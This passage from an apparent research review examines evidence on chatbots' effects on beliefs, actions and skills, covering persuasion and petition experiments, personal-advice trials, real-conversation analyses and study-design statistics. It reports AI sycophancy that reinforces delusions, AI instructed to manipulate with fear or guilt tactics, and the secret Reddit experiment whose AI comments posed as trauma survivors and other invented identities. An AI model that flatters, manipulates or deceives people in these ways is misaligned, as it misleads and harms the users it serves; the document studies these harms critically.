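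The simulated user also has no other source of information, and adding one can change the outcome. Suppose she is almost sure of the falsehood and talks to the chatbot that always tries to please but reports only true facts. Out of 100 replies, 64 support the falsehood and 36 the truth, a net 28 for the falsehood. Out of 100 facts from an impartial source, such as a doctor or a newspaper, 60 support the truth and 40 the falsehood, a net 20 for the truth. If she gets one outside fact for every reply, she stays deluded, but with two she gradually recovers. The model therefore best describes isolated people, including those who have withdrawn from friends because of the chatbot.

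She also reveals her leaning in every round. Many people do this when they describe a quarrel or a pet theory, but someone who asks a chatbot for the side effects of a vaccine gives it much less to agree with. She also cannot check anything she is told. The same is true of a person who believes they have discovered a hidden order in the universe, but a person with a mistaken theory about an engine can test it.

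Knowing about sycophancy may help real people less than it helps the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues point to Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose spirals were reported in the press. Both carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. In other research they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became warier, while others accepted it or even liked it.

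Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study allows a rough comparison with the model. In the model, a chatbot that always agreed would take the simulated user from even odds to 99% certainty of one answer or the other in about 17 replies on average. The study's participants had 12 conversations of up to 20 turns with an AI instructed to support their views, and ended up no more certain than people who talked to a neutral AI. Most people evidently give a chatbot's agreement far less weight than the model assumes. But an average can't rule out rare cases. If one user in a thousand spiralled, a group of 340 would probably contain none.

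## Does a change in stated belief predict what people do?

Most of the effects described so far are changes in ratings. Researchers often use ratings because every participant can give one within seconds, on any subject, and a 100-point scale registers small changes. Actions are harder to study because few people sign a petition or end a friendship in any given week, researchers usually can't observe those who do, and persuading participants to do anything that might really hurt them would be unethical.

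A rating can stand in for an action only if raising the rating makes the action more likely. It isn't enough that people with high ratings act more often. In *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions*, 75.0% of people who in early 2021 were willing to get vaccinated reported having done so by May, compared with 13.2% of those who were hesitant. But the willing may have been older, or more likely to have a doctor who urged them to get vaccinated. Such differences could explain the gap, and a video that raises someone's rating wouldn't change them.

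Experiments that change people's intentions are a better test. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 of them and found that raising intentions by 0.66 SD changed behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. At that rate, actual apologies would fall by about half as much as the willingness to make amends that Cheng and colleagues measured. Attitudes are less closely tied to action than intentions are. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behaviour, which falls to 0.14 after adjusting for past behaviour.

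In field trials on vaccination, this discount was not the same for every message, so researchers could not rely on ratings to pick the message that would change behaviour most. Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, found that text reminders worked best on patients when they used the language of ownership, such as "claim your dose". When the researchers showed the same reminders to people online, that language did not raise stated intentions, but a video that had not increased vaccination among patients did raise them. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, then tested messages that had raised intentions in an online experiment. Among 159,195 patients, these had no detectable advantage over a simple reminder.

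Such reversals may be unusual. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The vaccination trials may be an exception because many patients already wanted the vaccine but had not got round to it, so persuading them further could achieve little.

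### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI's effects on attitudes match its effects on behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in total, they randomly assigned each participant to one of ten real petitions (eight per experiment), on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and pig welfare. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

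Afterwards, anyone willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people acted after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one.

| Action | Experiment 1 (September 2025) | Experiment 2 (March 2026) |
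|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 | +19.7 |
| Share of their own bonus donated to the organization | +4.9 | Not measured |
| Directed the study's charity money to the organization and not elsewhere | +11.3 | +6.1 |

The effects on signing are large for such a short conversation, but the extra donation was only 8p on average. The effect on effort was even weaker. In the first experiment, people could raise 3p for the organization with each click of a button, up to 100 clicks. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The second experiment used newer models and found a larger effect on signing, but the researchers had also changed the instructions and two of the petitions, so the result doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive.

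### Do the same conversations change attitudes and behaviour?

Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

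The relationship could still be fairly strong. By the standard method, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. These intervals are wide despite the thousands of participants because each version of the AI contributes only one point to the calculation. Those points are also imprecise. With roughly 430 people per version in the first experiment, chance could easily move an estimated effect on signing by 2 percentage points, and such random errors tend to pull a correlation towards zero.

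The effect of giving information is better evidence that an approach can change attitudes more than another without changing behaviour more. In the first experiment, an AI told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for an AI given randomly chosen persuasion instructions. Yet they raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

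Self-reported learning followed the same pattern. Across the 15 versions, its correlation was 0.87 with the effect on support but −0.15 with the effect on signing. Fifteen points are enough to show that these correlations differ, although the first may be inflated because people who enjoyed a conversation may have rated both learning and support higher.

Studies that measure only attitudes may therefore rank AI systems or instructions wrongly. Fact-filled conversations, which earlier research found most persuasive, were the weakest of the eight strategies for winning signatures. However, all eight worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points.

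### Convincing doubters and mobilizing supporters

An exploratory analysis suggests that the two outcomes differ because attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the seven-point scale, which leaves strong supporters little room to move up, did not account for this pattern.

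Suppose that 50 of 100 people already support a petition. One AI raises the 50 doubters' ratings of support from 3 to 4, which raises the group's average by half a point, but wins no signatures. Another changes nobody's rating but gets 20 of the supporters to sign on the spot. A study that measured only ratings would find no effect from the second AI.

Changes in attitude and behaviour sometimes agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. AI changed political attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by an average of 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. But with only two persuaders, there was an even chance that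 the same one would come first in both experiments by luck. The AI also had different instructions in the two experiments, and in the second it concentrated on what a donation would achieve. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

All these experiments paid people for their attention, so they share the problem of forced exposure. The actions also took little effort (signing requires a minute and an email address), and the weak result for clicking suggests that the effects may shrink as actions take more. A real signature doesn't rule out demand effects either, because the form appeared within the study, minutes after an AI had urged people to fill it in. Still, it is harder to sign a stranger's petition insincerely than to give an insincere rating on a slider.

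The link between belief and action also varies with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. An AI argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds, or one of two food supplements. A comparison group instead read cards that were also slanted. Participants could then act, for example by donating, staking part of their bonus on their investment strategy, or giving up some of it for a trial of the supplement. They did not know that the charities, funds and supplements were invented.

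For investments, AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to stake money. For policies, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations. For supplements, an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but had no significant effect on either of the actions offered.

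Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to make commitments on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. This comparison pooled the experimental conditions, so it may reflect how readily people in each country agree to things in a study rather than how AI affects them.

### Following advice in everyday life

Researchers choose the petitions and invented supplements in their experiments, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually have a decision of their own to make, and they act on it outside the study. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial of such advice. Most of the 2,302 participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who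 had received personal advice reported following it. In the control group, 59.5% reported following suggestions the chatbot had made.

The 75.6% figure counts people who reported following the AI's advice, whether or not it changed what they did. Someone who already planned to see a doctor could truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to see one. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how many would have done the same things anyway. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests that they were not only carrying out existing plans. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so this is only a correlation.

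People's reports may also overstate how much of the advice they followed. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or want to give a good impression. Someone who tried one suggestion out of five might also answer yes. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), a study of advice on sleep, reports lower figures for individual recommendations. Participants followed a median of 48% of those from a personalized chatbot and 37% of those from a simpler one.

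In the UK trial, the intentions people stated straight after the conversation were a good predictor of what they later reported doing. This somewhat supports using stated intentions to predict behaviour, but the same link would appear if people who hadn't acted said they had in order to seem consistent.

Participants did not seem to become much more cautious when more was at risk. More than 60% reported following advice even when it was high-stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. These rates are not clear evidence of over-reliance, because the advice was mostly sound and following good advice is sensible. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful, and a filter had replaced those before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show whether people would have acted on bad advice. Some evidence suggests people are more selective than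 the headline figure implies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

The personal advice had no detectable lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. People who received it felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation and about the same two to three weeks later. Those who followed their advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but this was just as true of people who followed suggestions about a hobby. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

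### When behaviour is the wrong measure

People's actions can be a poor guide to epistemic harm. Someone who gives to a good charity because of an invented statistic has done some good but still believes something false. Someone who was convinced by a chatbot that the moon landings were faked may never have reason to act on that belief. Someone who already supports a cause and signs a petition because an AI suggested doing it now may have formed no new belief. In that case, the signature is evidence of political influence, which may be worrying for other reasons, but not of epistemic harm.

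Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues similarly distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even if it fails or leaves them better off. When they instructed the AI to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies about policies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs about policies or led people to act, so measuring outcomes alone would have missed the difference in tactics.

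For false beliefs and unwarranted confidence, comparing people's ratings with the truth is usually more direct than watching what they do. But over-reliance and lost skill concern behaviour. Researchers can test for over-reliance by seeing whether someone accepts a wrong answer they could have checked, and for lost skill by seeing whether they can still find the mistake without help. People's own ratings are a poor substitute for either test, as the month-long study of news stories showed.

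## What does evidence from ordinary use show?

Almost everyone in the AI experiments described so far knew they were in a study. People who argue on Reddit or talk to a chatbot at home have their own reasons for doing so, which largely removes the problems of forced exposure and demand characteristics. But outside a study, exposure to AI is not usually randomised, so it is harder to tell what would have happened without the AI.

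### A secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich did run a randomized experiment, without telling the people involved. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they reply with a delta symbol (Δ) and explain why.

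*Can AI Change Your View?*, a short abstract, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post to receive one of three kinds of AI comment. For a generic comment, the AI saw only the post. For a personalized one, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

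| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, in the community's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The delta has advantages as a measure because posters chose the subject themselves and could not have been trying to please researchers they didn't know about. But it is a public acknowledgement, which some people may give out of courtesy, and it can mark a small concession as well as a complete change of mind. Nobody asked the posters privately what they believed, either then or later. The forum also attracts unusually open people. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), an earlier study of the forum, those who post there accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view.

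In the headline result, AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but did not randomize posts between AI and human commenters. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts.

The human figure also depends on which comments are in the calculation. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers 3,690,687 comments on the forum's social and political posts, of which 38,165 earned a delta. Another 504,550 got a reply from the poster but no delta. The human success rate could therefore be either of these:

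- Among all comments: 38,165 / 3,690,687 ≈ 1%
- Among comments that the poster answered: 38,165 / (38,165 + 504,550) ≈ 7%

The Zurich team sensibly counted only direct replies to a post, which gives a rate of 3% for people. Using the 7% figure would overstate people's success relative to the AI's, because the AI's rate includes comments that posters ignored. The AI's personalized comments also did better than 98% of individual users with a long record of earning deltas. Comparing the AI with these users is a more demanding test than comparing it with the average comment, although they still chose which posts to answer.

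A larger problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the published rates imply roughly 70 deltas. If the deleted posts would have added none, the overall AI rate would be about 7% (70 / 1,061) instead of 15%. This is the worst case, and a fair comparison would also have to include human comments on deleted posts. But posters who felt they had lost the argument may have been more or less likely to delete their posts, and either would distort the results.

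The published counts are also hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. Those 1,783 comments may include follow-up replies in the same discussions. The comment archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, well above the 1,061 posts in the abstract. The team never published a full paper that might have explained the differences.

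Some of the AI's success may have come from lying about who was speaking. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the released comments and found that 43% contained a claim to an identity or life experience, such as being a lawyer or a survivor of trauma. A chatbot that people know to be an AI could not make such claims convincingly. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, so we can't tell whether invented identities were more common in some conditions than in others.

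These invented identities caused much of the anger that followed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after the experiment had finished. The Decoder also reports that the instructions to the AI falsely stated that users had consented. The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules, but later apologized.

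Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules. The university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The committee issued a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit threatened legal action and that the university confirmed the results would not be published.

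The experiment is reasonable evidence that undisclosed AI comments can lead people in a real online debate to say they have changed their minds. Its numbers are too uncertain to establish how often this happens or how much more persuasive AI is than people. Personalization made no clear difference. The community-style comments did worse than the other two types, but deleted posts could have affected that comparison too.

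### A week of conversations with Claude

Companies that run chatbots can study real conversations without intervening in them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for three forms of what it calls disempowerment potential: a conversation could give the user false beliefs (reality distortion), the user could let the AI make moral judgements for them, or the user could let it make decisions that depend on their values.

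The researchers had a small AI model remove conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for each form, from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion, which includes confirming a user's delusion or supplying fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

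Milder problems were much more common on some subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of problem, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks about their marriage.

A rare event can still affect many people when a system is used this widely. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude, 100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 of these would involve severe reality distortion. How many people that represents depends on how often the same ones come back:

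- If each conversation involves a different person, 76,000 × 365 ≈ 28 million people are affected in a year.
- If the same people have one such conversation every day, only 76,000 are.

The study can't show which is closer to the truth, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. The share of users affected may also be much larger than the share of conversations affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and an estimate by Anthropic that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship. The two figures cover different people and somewhat different uses, but they show how far apart the share of users and the share of conversations can be.

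Small classification errors can also distort the estimated rate of a rare category. If 40 in every 100,000 conversations are truly severe, and the AI classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 36 others, it will report 76 severe cases. Nearly half of these will be mistakes, even though the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but by that measure a moderate case rated as severe counts as a success. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.076%.

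These ratings describe a conversation's potential effects on a user. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual effects, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, including users who had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that seemed at odds with their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and immediately regretting it. The researchers think they missed many cases, because people who still believe something false have no reason to complain about it.

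But a belief that appears in a conversation did not necessarily come from it. Someone who tells Claude that it has opened their eyes to a plot may have been convinced already, or might have found the same encouragement in an online forum. To measure Claude's effect, the researchers would have needed to know what similar people came to believe after a different reply or no conversation. The lack of this comparison is the main weakness of conversation records, and a larger sample doesn't fix it.

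The records are more useful for showing how such conversations go wrong. Sharma and colleagues examined summaries of the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion. In these cases, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already thought, especially about other people's thoughts and feelings, and seldom made things up. Users typically asked for confirmation and then built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

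### Nineteen people with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from a much smaller and more extreme group, 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o. Around half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and around half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide.

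An AI model labelled the messages using 28 categories that the researchers had developed while reading the logs. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write them.

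The researchers found participants mainly through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, along with publicity and referrals from journalists. They then left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study therefore selected on the outcome, because everyone in it had already experienced the harm the researchers wanted to explain. Suppose all 19 participants had a flattering chatbot. If 95% of all chatbot users have one, we would expect about 18 of the 19 (0.95 × 19) to have one even if flattery had no effect on delusions. To find out whether flattery raises the risk, researchers would also need logs from similar people who did not become delusional.

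For the same reason, the study doesn't show how common these episodes are. The nineteen cases could come from a hundred such people or a hundred thousand. Moore and colleagues make neither claim, and they say their categories are meant to characterize these conversations, not to diagnose delusions.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same people's logs to study whether the chatbots had influenced them or merely echoed them. By their count, 15.3% of users' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 28.6% of the chatbots'. They built a statistical model that uses the earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether the next one will. In the model, each such message can influence later messages from both the user and the chatbot. This influence fades with each turn, but the effects of several messages can add up.

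The model's predictions were much better when it included the chatbot's influence on users. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence over whole conversations. They typically multiplied the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion by about 3, while the chatbot's influence on users multiplied the odds that a user's next message would do so by about 1.5.

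In Chandra and colleagues' simulation of delusional spiraling, by contrast, a sycophantic chatbot responded only to the opinion the user had just expressed. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that stopped flattering its user might still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its own earlier messages.

Mehta and colleagues note that prediction does not prove cause. If a user pastes in a chapter about their theory of the universe, the user and the AI may both write about it for the next hour, and their messages will predict one another even if neither is persuading the other. The labels could add to this problem, because the AI that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it. For about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional, most human raters disagreed. A randomized experiment would settle the question of cause but would be unethical.

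### Students and endoscopists

The best field evidence on skill comes from a randomized trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school and published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version with instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. A third group used only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without AI.

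Both chatbots helped students during practice, and the tutoring version helped more. But in the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse than students without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as students without AI. Because the researchers assigned classes at random, and the lessons and exam were part of school life, this is strong evidence that unrestricted help can hinder learning.

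The trial shows students failing to gain a skill, not losing one they already had. It covered one subject in one school, the exam came soon after practice, and students used AI when the timetable required it. A student who chooses when to ask a chatbot for help might use it only after trying the problem, or might use it to avoid trying.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the months before and after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of patients after they had begun using AI for some of their work. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without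 it.

Other things could have changed at the same time. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even when they used AI, the detection rate was no higher than before AI was introduced. Since AI has generally raised detection in randomized trials, the patients or working conditions probably differed between the two periods.

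If so, the raw fall in detection exaggerates any loss of skill. Comparing procedures with and without AI within the later period is fairer, but this measures how much AI helps at the time, not how much skill doctors have lost. The study lacks a comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI. If detection fell there too, AI was not the cause. The study is a good reason to look for lost skill in medicine, but it is weak evidence of how much has been lost.

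### Voters and people who search

Lennart Luettgau and others at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed the British public around the general election of July 2024. A substantial minority of those who used chatbots said they had recently done so to get political information relevant to their vote. This partly answers the objection that people see political content from AI only when researchers pay them to, though it relies on respondents remembering their use correctly.

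The researchers could not tell from the survey alone whether the chatbots had informed or misled these voters. Comparing what users and non-users know would not answer this either, because people who follow politics may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to know the answers already. The researchers therefore ran randomized trials in which people researched political questions with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Using a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching did.

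Participants were given questions to research, so the trials were not field experiments. But internet search is a realistic comparison, because many voters would otherwise use it. The result suggests that switching from search to chatbots need not leave voters worse informed. This applies to questions with factual answers, and the result would not reveal a slant in how a chatbot assesses two parties' plans.

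Many people now get AI answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. In 2025 the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing records of American adults and found that they clicked on links less often when Google showed such a summary. People may click less because they accept the summary without checking it, or because Google shows summaries more often for kinds of question that need fewer clicks anyway. Browsing records also don't show whether anyone came away with a false belief.

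### What trials of individuals can miss

Much of the evidence from ordinary use describes people's lives better than laboratory evidence does, but is weaker at establishing causes. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that the usual trials are too narrow even when they identify the cause correctly. They write about AI that corrects false beliefs and draw on transcripts from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy dialogues. They say these trials treat persuasion as a short-term change in one person's mind after exposure to a message, and overlook the effect of people's surroundings and ideas about AI on how they receive the message.

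The same reply may seem like expert advice to one person and a company script to another. Some participants who resisted the AI thought it naively believed whatever it was told. Others thought that liberals had programmed all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues worry that a failed attempt at persuasion could strengthen such people's beliefs or turn them against AI in general. They also point out that researchers can't fully control the treatment, because every conversation is different.

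A defender of trials has good answers to several of these points. Random assignment spreads different ideas about AI evenly between groups, so the average effect already accounts for them. Psychotherapy also varies from patient to patient, yet researchers can still test whether offering it helps. A trial can check whether more people became surer of their belief after the persuasive conversation than after an unrelated one, while an angry transcript doesn't show that anyone became surer. In the conspiracy study, the effect was still present two months later, after participants had gone back to their usual friends and news sources.

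Wardle and colleagues accept that trials are good at establishing causes, but want other methods used alongside them. Their criticism of trials is strongest where beliefs depend on a group. A trial that follows only the people who used the chatbot cannot measure its effect on anyone they talk to. If each person the chatbot misleads convinces two friends, the trial will count only a third of those misled. If a trial includes few people whose family and friends would reject them for changing their minds, it may also overstate how well a correction would work for such people.

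Trials can be broader than this. Bastani and colleagues randomized whole classes of students who could talk to one another, and measured their learning rather than their opinions of the AI. But Wardle and colleagues are right that an average can hide opposite reactions, and reading transcripts is a good way to find out which reactions to look for.

### Comparing the field with the laboratory

Laboratory studies and studies of real use agree most clearly on how chatbots mislead people. In Batista and Griffiths' number game and Conlon and Schwardmann's economic tasks, the main problem was evidence selected to fit what the user already thought. Sharma and colleagues found much the same in real conversations, where Claude misled people by confirming their beliefs far more often than by inventing facts. The studies used quite different methods, so this pattern is unlikely to be a product of the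 laboratory tasks.

Both settings also provide evidence that people like agreement, though it is less clear. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering chatbot to the critical one. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate, and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The users had not seen an alternative reply, so this doesn't show that they would have rejected a more balanced one.

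The Turkish trial supports the finding on skill from Rani and colleagues' month-long study, in which a chatbot made people more accurate at spotting fake news only while they were using it. Unlike that study, the trial included a group without AI. It also shows that the harm to skill depends on how the chatbot helps, since a version that gave hints largely avoided it.

The accounts of growing delusions need not conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, in which people's certainty did not grow on average. About 340 people each had 12 conversations with the sycophantic chatbot, or about 4,100 in all. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, only about three of these conversations would involve severe reality distortion. The rate would probably be higher for a deliberately sycophantic chatbot discussing personal problems.

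Laboratory and field results on persuasion are harder to compare. The Reddit experiment counted people who publicly acknowledged a change of view, while most laboratory studies measured average movement along a scale. A delta rate of 17% could mean a large or a small average shift, depending on how far each person moved. The people on Reddit had also asked to hear opposing arguments, which may explain why the experiment seems to conflict with field studies in which political campaigns hardly changed anyone's vote.

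This field evidence doesn't measure the benefits that some laboratory studies found. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors, and Costello and colleagues found that AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, but not those in which Claude corrected a mistake, so we can't tell from their counts whether ordinary use leaves people with more false beliefs or fewer.

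## Which study designs would give trustworthy evidence?

Most experiments on AI and belief lack realism, while most records of real use have no comparison group. Researchers in economics, medicine and psychology have designs that come closer to providing both, and a few teams have begun using them to study chatbots. Each design solves only one or two problems, and some need far more participants than a typical laboratory study.

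### Sampling tasks as well as people

An experiment with 1,000 people and one task can give a precise estimate for that task while showing little about others. Suppose researchers want the average effect of a chatbot over everything people use it for. They give half the participants the chatbot and half no AI, and each person does one task. In SD units, the standard error of the estimated average is:

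standard error = √(s² / k + 4 / N)

Here N is the number of people, k is the number of tasks, and s measures how much the chatbot's true effect varies from task to task. Adding people shrinks only the second term. The table shows the 95% margin of error if s is 0.15, an invented but plausible figure.

| Design | Margin if researchers ignore differences between tasks | Margin for the average over all tasks |
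|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1,000 people | ±0.12 | ±0.32 |
| 1 task, 10,000 people | ±0.04 | ±0.30 |
| 20 tasks, 1,000 people | ±0.12 | ±0.14 |

Recruiting ten times as many people for the same task barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 1,000 people over 20 tasks cuts it by more than half. With 20 tasks, the researchers can also estimate s from their data, which they can't do with one task.

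Statisticians call tasks a random factor when the analysis treats them, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when the number of stimuli, such as tasks, is fixed, adding participants often cannot raise a study's chance of detecting a real effect beyond a limit. In one of their examples, each stimulus appears in only one condition and the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations. If differences between stimuli account for 30% of the variation in answers, the limit is about 20% with 8 stimuli and 70% with 32.

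Ignoring such differences also produces false positives, as *The generalizability crisis* argues. In a well-known example from memory research, Alan Baddeley and colleagues found that people remembered short words better than long ones, using words they had matched on everything except pronunciation time. According to *Phonological similarity in the serial recall task hinders item recall*, other researchers replicated the result many times with the original words, but every attempt with new words chosen by the same rules failed, so the replications had confirmed the effect only for the original words.

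Studies of AI should test several versions of a chatbot's hidden instructions. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that using too few stimuli can make it unclear what a study is measuring. For example, instructions that make a chatbot sycophantic may also make it wordier or more cheerful. If several differently worded sets of instructions have the same effect, sycophancy is more likely to be the cause.

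To find out how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use, researchers should draw their study tasks from records of that use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%, while only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A random sample of 1,000 messages would therefore include about 19 on these last subjects, which worry researchers most.

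The solution is to draw extra cases from the rare category and then give each of them less weight. Suppose a chatbot makes people 0.30 SD too certain when they discuss relationships and 0.02 SD too certain otherwise, and that researchers take 20% of their tasks from the first category:

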